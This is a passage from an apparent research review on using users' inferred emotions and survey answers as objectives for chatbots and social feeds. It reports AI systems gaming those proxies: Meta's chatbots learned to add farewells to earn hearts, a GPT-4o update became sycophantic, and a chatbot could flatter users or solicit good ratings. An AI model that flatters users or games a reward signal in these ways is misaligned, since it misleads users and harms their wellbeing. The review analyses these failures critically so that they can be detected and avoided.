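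Han and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. To check the model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot and compared the scores with the actual change in the rate of hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. Few measures of emotion have done as well in any test, but Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts.

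For the experiment, the researchers trained three chatbots with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
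| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness, as scored by a model that imitates expert raters, fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety got slightly worse. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts gave some proper refusals a low score.

### Why the replies said "bye"

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, after they have thanked the chatbot and it has wished them a nice day. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The chatbots learned to produce more farewells, but a farewell doesn't make a conversation go well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake causal Goodhart.

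Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply with the higher predicted score said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The most strongly tuned chatbot sometimes said "bye" several times in a row, especially when the user's messages made no sense.

For every 100,000 replies, that chatbot received about 28 more hearts than the untuned one and wrote about 2,080 more replies containing "bye". The farewells probably don't account for most of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" still received twice the average number of hearts, the additional ones would have raised the total by only about 2%. Farewells that used other words would add something, but much of the 28% increase probably came from a change in tone, as the tuned chatbots were more cheerful and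 used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may well have preferred the warmer replies.

The software that predicted hearts worked reasonably well. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two tuned chatbots, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. But hearts were a poor measure of conversation quality, and a company that looked only at them would have released the least helpful of the three chatbots. Han and colleagues noticed the problem because they had other scores and read some of the replies. They considered the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance and suggest that future training should reward hearts only when a reply is also very helpful.

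They did not ask users how they felt, so the experiment can't establish whether 28% more hearts meant better moods.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

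The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Because the company made the changes together, its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The explanation is still plausible, because Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this kind of training increases agreement with users' false beliefs when agreeable replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

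The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later described this as the wrong call. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

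A thumbs-up is a deliberate rating, unlike an emotion that software infers. But someone who has just read a flattering reply probably feels good as well as approving of it. An estimate of mood from the user's next message might therefore have favoured the same replies, and a company that checked the update this way could have made the same decision.

Developers can also train against sycophancy. In 2026, Anthropic described a method in which its model Claude writes two replies to an invented relationship problem and another copy of Claude grades them against the company's written principles. Anthropic tested new models by having them continue from the first part of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This training method replaces the user's immediate reaction with a judgement about what a good reply would be, so its results depend heavily on the principles and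 on how well the grader applies them.

### Rewarding the emotions of simulated users

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a chatbot to improve a simulated user's emotions. A language model plays a user with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model reasons about how that user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

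The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" means the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning steps. It doesn't mean a real person would have felt the same way, though Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 situations in which someone needed support. Its average final emotion score on a benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user's score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost very little of its ability in mathematics and none in coding. These results show that reinforcement learning can greatly raise an emotion score when the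 score is available after every reply.

However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing. The chatbot had learned to please that language model's version of an upset person, which may not be much like a real one. In everyday small talk, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. With simulated users who were more reserved and harder to satisfy, it scored 59.6 instead of 79.2.

As training went on, the chatbot's replies contained much more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as real empathic skill. Some evidence supports them, since the chatbot did not raise its score simply by writing longer replies, and the little advice it gave went from lowering the simulated users' mood to raising it. But flattery, like sympathy, can raise an emotion score. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, so the simulated users never found out whether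 the encouragement they received was justified.

### Liking and wanting

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

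The researchers studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion and confiding in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 that corresponded to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it in different amounts to create five chatbots, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots and to either personal or political topics.

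Psychologists distinguish liking (the pleasure people get from something) from wanting (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

On the first day, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots a little and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm ones more helpful. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people enjoy a warm one in the long run.

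Attachment, by contrast, grew. People who had talked to warm chatbots were sadder when the conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, though their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Appeal and attachment were both highest with moderately warm chatbots, and the warmest one seems to have put people off.

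About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation in people's answers would also put many of them in this group, so comparing the chatbots gives better evidence than the overall figure. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. The difference was about one more person for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

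Right after a conversation, people felt 2.5 points better with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, although this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also showed no clear difference in loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

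A system rewarded for people's mood at the end of each conversation would have chosen a warm chatbot, but in this trial that choice would not have measurably improved their wellbeing a few weeks later. A hedonist could reply that several pleasant minutes a day are worth having, and on average the warm chatbots did no detectable harm to emotional health. The trial tested brief daily conversations in a general population, so it can't rule out larger effects on people who talk to a chatbot for hours or are already in distress.

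### Advice that people follow

Good advice might improve someone's life even if it is unpleasant to hear. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed any advice and how they were doing.

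About 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies but had also received some suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Yet at the follow-up, those who had discussed a problem were no better off than the control group. The difference on a combined wellbeing score was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

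Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked about a problem felt slightly worse than the control group. A chatbot rewarded for the user's mood a minute later could therefore raise its score by steering people away from their problems and towards their hobbies. The trial gives no evidence that this would have left them worse off, since neither group did better in the end, but a single conversation is a weak test of what advice can do.

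People who followed advice did improve more than people who didn't. The same was true in the control group, and the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to follow advice. People ready to make changes in their lives may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

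In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. If flattery does have this effect, training a chatbot to please would make people more likely to follow its advice without improving the advice.

### Emotions that companies observe

Companies also look for emotion in conversations without training their chatbots to change it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when people came to Claude for coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice, their messages typically became more positive as the conversation went on. The analysis started from a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations, 2.9% of which involved this kind of use.

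According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic's Miles McCain said the company couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits but found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. The researchers also called the results preliminary and acknowledged the limits of measuring "expressed sentiment".

Those limits are serious because people usually open such a conversation by describing what is wrong, and many will end it by saying thank you even if it hasn't helped much. Some would have felt better after half an hour anyway. The finding is still useful for monitoring, because a chatbot that regularly left people sounding more desperate would be alarming. As a reward, the same measure would have much the same weakness as Meta's hearts, which people also tend to give when a conversation ends pleasantly.

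*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared classifier results with users' own reports. The researchers wrote 25 questions for a language model to answer about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. They applied these to over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Among the roughly 400 people for whom they had both kinds of data, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that the model marked as emotional.

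This suggests that the classifiers pick up something real about how people relate to the chatbot, though not necessarily how they feel. Most of the heavy users in the study hardly ever had conversations with emotional cues, but a few showed certain cues in more than half of their conversations. A company that tracked only the average would learn almost nothing about those few.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a trial that the same researchers also ran. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of topic.

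The engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but the language of the people talking to it was no more emotional. Software that scored whole transcripts for warmth could therefore have shown an improvement when only the chatbot's side had changed.

People also spent longer with the engaging voice: 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those using text. This comparison is harder to interpret than a simple one between the randomised groups, because the voice affected how long people talked.

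On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't separate its effects from those of holidays or the time of year.

### People who use chatbots a lot

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the required five minutes a day, so someone having a lonely month might have used it more because they were lonely.

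Studies of people who already use AI companions have the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or personal use had lower wellbeing at the second survey. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the association.

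The chatbots may have taken up time that users would otherwise have spent with friends. People who had lost touch with friends, or who were doing badly for other reasons, may also have turned to the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured companionship, time with other people and wellbeing at the same second survey, so the order of events is unclear. The amount people had used the chatbot a year earlier did not directly predict their later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for current use. The indirect associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

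Experiments on loneliness are more encouraging in the short term, but their results depend on what the AI companion is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, loneliness fell more among people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day than among those who texted an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

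### The Flourish trial

The best evidence here that a chatbot can improve people's wellbeing over several weeks comes from a trial of an app called Flourish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list. The researchers asked students with access to use the app at least twice a week, and on average these students used it on three or four days.

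By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive affect than the waiting group. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, several times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew more. Their scores for flourishing, which covers meaning and relationships as well as feeling, held steady while the waiting group's fell. The researchers found no effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress.

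The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The students knew whether they had the app, and those on the waiting list received nothing in its place, so some of the improvement may have come from getting attention or wanting to give the right answers. Most of the statistically significant changes over time were only just significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it. Even so, this randomised trial followed students for weeks and found benefits on most of the several aspects of wellbeing it measured.

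It also tested a different kind of product from Meta's and Tencent's chatbots. Flourish begins by asking users how they feel, so it doesn't have to infer this from their messages. Its chatbot then suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things, going for a walk or complimenting somebody. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the activities involving other people contributed to the social benefits, but the trial compared the whole app with no app, so it can't show which part worked. If they are right, a chatbot trained only on the mood of the user's next message would have been unlikely to learn to make these suggestions, because the benefits come after the user has put the phone away.

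## Which wellbeing measures could guide a media system, and in what role

The students who used Flourish may have benefited mostly from what they did away from their phones, and a score computed from their next message would have missed those benefits. A developer who wants more benefits like these needs a measure that can detect them. How good the measure has to be depends on how it is used. A measure that would be a bad sole objective for a chatbot may still be useful for evaluating it twice a year.

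### Six candidates compared

The table rates inferred affect and five alternatives that involve asking people. "Gaming" means raising the number (or, for harms, lowering it) without helping anyone. The ratings are rough judgements, some based on little evidence.

| Measure | Validity | Sensitivity to media | Delay | Cost | Ease of gaming | Respect for the user's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
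| Inferred affect | Weak for individuals, mixed for groups | High, but wording changes too | Minutes | Very low | Very easy | Low, since nobody asks the user |
| Momentary self-report | Good for affect | Moderate | Minutes | Moderate | Easy | Low to moderate |
| Life satisfaction | Good for people's overall view of their lives | Very low | Weeks or months | High | Hard but possible | High |
| Judgements afterwards, such as regret | Good for whether the time was well spent | High | Minutes to days | Moderate | Moderate | High |
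| Eudaimonic scales | Good for meaning and purpose | Probably low | Months | High | Moderate | High if the user shares the scale's values |
| Specific harms, such as lost sleep | Good for that harm only | Moderate to high | Days | Moderate | Moderate | High for harms the user wants to avoid |

The broadest measures of wellbeing are the hardest for a feed to change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024), a summary of a workshop with people from several platforms, reports that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, users reported 2% less negative social comparison, but their general wellbeing didn't change. One platform's advice was that "a narrow scope works". For example, a company can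 reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers much more easily than make teenagers happier in general.

Life satisfaction ratings also come too late for a feed's algorithm to learn much from them. If someone watches 100 videos a day and rates their life satisfaction once a month, the system gets one rating after 3,000 videos, and most of that rating depends on the person's job, health and family.

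Users' judgements after using a feed are a reasonable compromise. They concern something the feed did, and they let users apply their own standards, so a person who wanted a silly half-hour can say it was worth it. They are also closer than clicks to the preferences of the reflective "system 2" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Eudaimonic scales may detect losses that pleasant experiences hide. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot developers should look beyond immediate satisfaction to people's thinking skills, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A doctor could have rated every conversation highly while losing expertise.

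A company can measure a specific harm, such as lost sleep, without settling what wellbeing is, because losing sleep is bad for people on almost any theory. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Feeds* that many teenagers say they lose track of time on social media at night. The research links long use with less sleep but hasn't yet established how much of this comes from feeds that maximise engagement. A survey could ask "Did this app keep you up later than you meant to stay up?", which leaves users to decide when they want to go to bed.

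### How each measure fails if a system maximises it

A feed can raise inferred affect by changing how people write rather than how they feel. Asking people how they feel avoids this problem, but the software may still control when it asks. If users rate their mood at 8 out of 10 after comedy and 5 after news, and the app asks equally often after each, the average is 6.5. If the app learns to ask after comedy nine times out of ten, the average rises to 7.7 even though the feed is the same. A chatbot can also ask for good ratings, as drivers ask passengers for five stars.

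A system could raise people's life satisfaction by lowering their expectations. A feed could do this by choosing whom users compare themselves with. A chatbot could do it more directly, by talking someone out of applying for a job they might not get. Their present job would seem better once they stopped imagining another.

Regret falls when people spend their evenings better, but also when they change their minds about what a good evening is. A user who regrets watching three hours of videos may stop regretting it after enough creators have joked that everyone does it. A chatbot that advised someone to leave a partner could reduce that person's regret by assuring them for the next month that they were right.

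People can also gain a sense of purpose from something that is ruining their lives. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely reported case in which a chatbot kept reinforcing a user's feeling of progress and urgency for days while the user's sleep and eating got worse. That user might have scored very well on a questionnaire about meaning.

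Reducing a single harm is a poor sole objective, even when the harm is real. An app could most reliably avoid disrupting sleep by being so dull that nobody opens it. It could also save its most absorbing videos for the morning, when they would take time from work instead.

The measures fail in different ways, so a company that tracks several is more likely to notice when one is misleading. The chatbot user's lost sleep, for example, would have counted against the high score for purpose. A system that has to do well on every measure has fewer ways to raise its scores without improving wellbeing, though a powerful one might still find a way that none of the measures detects.

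### What platforms already ask

Platforms mostly ask users about single posts or videos. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of these questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The company therefore gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

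Kuaishou shows its satisfaction survey only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or seen half of it, so people who swipe away at once in disgust are never asked. Li and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. This is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, since they introduced the survey because behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction.

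Meta compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), collecting between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each in 18 countries. The questions were whether a video was worth the viewer's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about worth and 0.58 with answers about interests, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable.

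Meta surveyed users after randomly chosen videos, including ones they had skipped, and weighted the answers so that respondents resembled other users in age, region and activity. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the company has recorded, so if people in a bad mood dismiss surveys, the results will still look better than they should.

Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the survey question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day, so the question measures engagement as much as value. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, and they might well have said they were likely to return.

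Small changes in wording can affect the answers too. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get different results when they ask whether a post makes the respondent angry than when they ask whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and hardly anyone chooses less than 4 for it on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to get more varied answers.

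Companies can also choose a survey question because of the answers users give to it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. The policy may have been sensible, but users' answers then added legitimacy to a decision the company had already largely made.

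Despite these problems, item surveys have improved some feeds. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Predicting answers for everyone else

Because so few people answer, platforms train models to predict what the others would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this for short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5, and engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no. A small model then learns to predict the answer, mainly from the main ranking model's existing predictions of what the viewer will do. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted score and demotes those with a low one.

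When the new model labels a video as a match, viewers agree 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb. In an experiment with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is good evidence of an improvement because the ratings came from viewers, not from the model. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so Meta did not have to give up engagement to improve the ratings.

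However, predicting answers brings back the proxy problem. Almost all views come without an answer from the viewer, so the system ranks videos using a new combination of engagement predictions that approximates other people's answers. If the model overrates certain videos, the system will show more of them.

Suppose viewers approve of 50% of sensational videos and 70% of tutorials, but the model predicts 80% for sensational videos and 70% for tutorials. A feed split equally between the two has a predicted approval of 75% and a real one of 60%. A feed of only sensational videos has a predicted approval of 80% and a real one of 50%. The system would choose the second feed and report an improvement, even though real approval would be lower.

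A company can catch this by continuing to survey random viewers of the new feed and comparing their answers with the predictions. Retraining the model on the new answers will fix the errors the company found, but the system may then find others. Even a perfect model would predict only how well a video matches someone's interests, and people can be very interested in things that make them miserable.

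The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts predicted answers as a reasonable alternative when a platform has no direct statement of a user's preferences. A model that predicts answers at least starts from what some users have explicitly said. That is a fair reason to prefer its predictions to engagement data, but it does not justify ceasing to ask users directly.

### Five roles for a measure

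None of the six candidates is good enough to be the only objective of a system that searches widely.

A flawed measure can do less damage as one term among several, like the predicted survey answers in Facebook's ranking formula, because the other terms limit its effect. But they can also outweigh it. Suppose that with feed A, 70% of users say their time was well spent and 4% say they lost sleep, while with feed B the figures are 76% and 7%. A company that subtracts the second figure from the first will choose feed B, by 69 to 66.

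If the company instead sets a limit and rejects any feed that makes more than 5% of users lose sleep, it will choose feed A. Limits suit serious harms, because extra enjoyment for some people shouldn't justify seriously harming others. However, somebody has to choose the number, and a system that gains by approaching the limit will end up close to it. The company then needs precise measurements, because with 1,000 answers, a true rate of 5% could easily be measured as anything from 3.6% to 6.4%.

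Inferred affect is probably best used as an alarm, meaning a signal that prompts people to investigate but that the software does not learn from. If users' posts become much gloomier the day after a release, an engineer should find out why, and checking a false alarm takes only an afternoon. Surveys of specific experiences can also serve as alarms. Meta has regularly asked users whether they had encountered things like bullying or nudity in the past seven days. Alarms should cover groups as well as averages because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

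An audit measure is one that the company keeps out of training so that it can independently check the training's effects. The company should also not base employees' bonuses on it. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) recounts how YouTube pursued a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. In 2016, its engineers found around 150 changes, some of which increased watch time by as little as 0.2%. If YouTube had rewarded them for raising life satisfaction scores, they would probably have found many small ways to do so, including some that raised the survey scores without improving anyone's life.

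Stray sees an advantage in giving such targets to managers, who can do things a ranking algorithm can't, such as replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. A company could get both benefits by giving its managers one measure and its auditors another.

### Auditing inferred affect with past experiments

A company that already tests changes on randomly chosen users can find out whether inferred affect is a good guide for choosing between feeds. In each experiment, it computes the change's effect on the affect inferred from all participants' posts. Several weeks later, it surveys both groups, including people who have stopped using the app, and computes the effect on how they say they feel. It then compares the two effects across many experiments. This method adapts the test for surrogate outcomes in medicine.

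The surveys have to be large because the effects are small. For arms of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the company wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. To detect an effect of 0.03, which is half the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020, the company needs answers from about 17,400 people per arm. If one person in ten answers, it has to invite 174,000 per arm. If it also surveys the same people beforehand, and their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, it needs only about 11,200 people per arm to answer.

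These are invented results from five experiments:

| Change to the feed | Effect on inferred affect | Effect on reported affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile political posts | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| More posts from close friends | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Prompts to share old photos | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Sad posts ranked lower | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| No notifications after 11 p.m. | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The two columns correlate at −0.83. A company that relied on inferred affect would have introduced the photo prompts, hidden the sad posts, and rejected the quieter nights. It could have made these mistakes even if happier users wrote happier posts.

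Five experiments are far too few to establish this, though. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.99 to 0.20. Even with 17,400 people per arm, a reported effect of 0.02 isn't reliably different from zero. With 40 experiments, a correlation of 0.5 would have an interval from about 0.22 to 0.70, but the company would need 1.4 million questionnaire answers. Only the largest platforms could collect that many, and even they would take a long time. Tripuraneni and colleagues could use 307 experiments because their long-term measure didn't require a questionnaire.

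The company should also leave the survey respondents out of the inferred score, so that the two effects are measured in different people. Otherwise, chance differences between the arms could make the measures seem to agree, as they can in Netflix's experiments.

Auditing changes one at a time will miss harm that builds up slowly. Twenty changes that each lower wellbeing by 0.005 standard deviations add up to 0.1. Detecting one of these changes would take about 628,000 people per arm, but detecting their total effect would take about 1,600. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep design changes from a "holdout" group for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them. A holdout will still miss some effects, because if design changes reward anger and creators across the platform become angrier, people in the holdout group will see the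 angrier posts too.

### Who decides what to aim for

Statistics can show that a measure tracks wellbeing poorly, but not whose wellbeing should count. Stray argues that companies should consider communities as well as individual users, and that adding up individual scores isn't enough. For example, a navigation app might please every driver by sending them all down a quiet street, but its user surveys would leave out the residents affected by the traffic.

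Stray proposes that companies identify the communities they affect, involve them in choosing a measure, set it as a goal for managers or algorithms, and evaluate the results. Researchers tried something similar with a charity that delivers donated food. Donors, drivers and the organisations receiving the food each helped build a model of their preferred trade-offs, and the system used a voting rule to combine the models' rankings for each delivery.

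Facebook's experience shows why the last step matters. In 2018, the company told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", because research had linked active contact with friends to higher wellbeing. It surveyed people about which interactions they considered meaningful and trained a model to predict them. Stray noted that the company had published no evaluation of the effects on users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months. A survey of that size should have detected all but small effects, but it couldn't have detected benefits to whole communities, because people in both groups lived in the same communities.

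Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms should aim for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit users' considered, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. This is close to a desire theory of wellbeing. They prefer signals that users give deliberately and clearly, such as settings and survey answers, to quick reactions. Inferred affect meets this standard poorly because users don't state it and its meaning is often ambiguous.

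*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* supports this approach. It found that people were better off with recommendations based on who they ideally wanted to be than with recommendations based on their actual choices, although engagement was somewhat lower.

Moehring and colleagues include long-term retention among their clear signals, which is a weakness because people can keep returning to something they wish they could give up. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests a better check, which is to have outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control. It treats widespread reports of either as evidence that a platform is failing its users.

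For chatbots, Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot does what they ask, thinks with them, or challenges them as a coach would. The developer would follow up with users days or weeks later, using their answers first to evaluate the chatbot and only later, if the answers prove valid, to train it. This order is sensible, but once the answers are used for training, the developer needs another measure to audit the chatbot.

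Some people object that this is paternalistic because a company would decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, be told why whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be free to overrule it. They concede that labels and default settings could still steer people.

Defaults may matter more than the choice itself. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on hiding like counts, which found that 0.72% of people turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. A wellbeing mode that people have to look for might therefore reach very few of them, and perhaps not those who need it most. Moehring and colleagues suggest letting adults switch easily between feeds and giving minors a feed that prioritises long-term value by default. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a default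 that maximises engagement is also a company's decision about how people should spend their time.

Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, object to treating wellbeing as an individual score at all. They argue that wellbeing depends heavily on things like income, housing, race and access to health care, and that talk of "time well spent" lets platforms hold users responsible for their own distress. They would oppose, for example, a dashboard that prompts an exhausted night-shift worker to scroll less.

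Their argument is weaker against an audit used to hold the company responsible, because with random assignment, income and housing can't explain a difference between the arms. The audit still wouldn't show whether poor housing was a bigger problem than the feed, and its average could hide harm to one group. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* adds that a number can create an illusion of objectivity and so remove political decisions from democratic control. It recommends letting affected people help define the measure, for instance by deciding which of two posts should rank higher.

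### Consent and the law

Consent is easier to get for an audit than for a feed that scores mood. In an audit, a company can ask survey respondents whether it may link their answers to their activity, and leave out anyone who refuses. A feed that infers everyone's mood also needs data from people who haven't taken a survey, and the dispute over Facebook's emotional contagion experiment suggests that many of them won't accept a clause in the terms of use as consent.

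The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but on the current official reading its rules do not cover text. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) quotes the Act's definition, which applies to systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from "biometric data", such as faces and voices. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) points out that the ban doesn't repeat the word "biometric", so a court could conceivably apply it to text.

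The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take the narrower view. The law firm CMS reports in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* that the guidelines' examples of permitted systems include those that infer emotions from written text and those that call centres use to track customers' emotions by voice. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

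A social media feed that scored its users' posts would therefore fall outside the ban, both because it would use text and because it would operate outside workplaces and schools. A feed that filmed users' smiles would count as emotion recognition, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit all such systems. The Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, citing its limited reliability. The evidence on posts raises similar concerns about inferring emotion from text.

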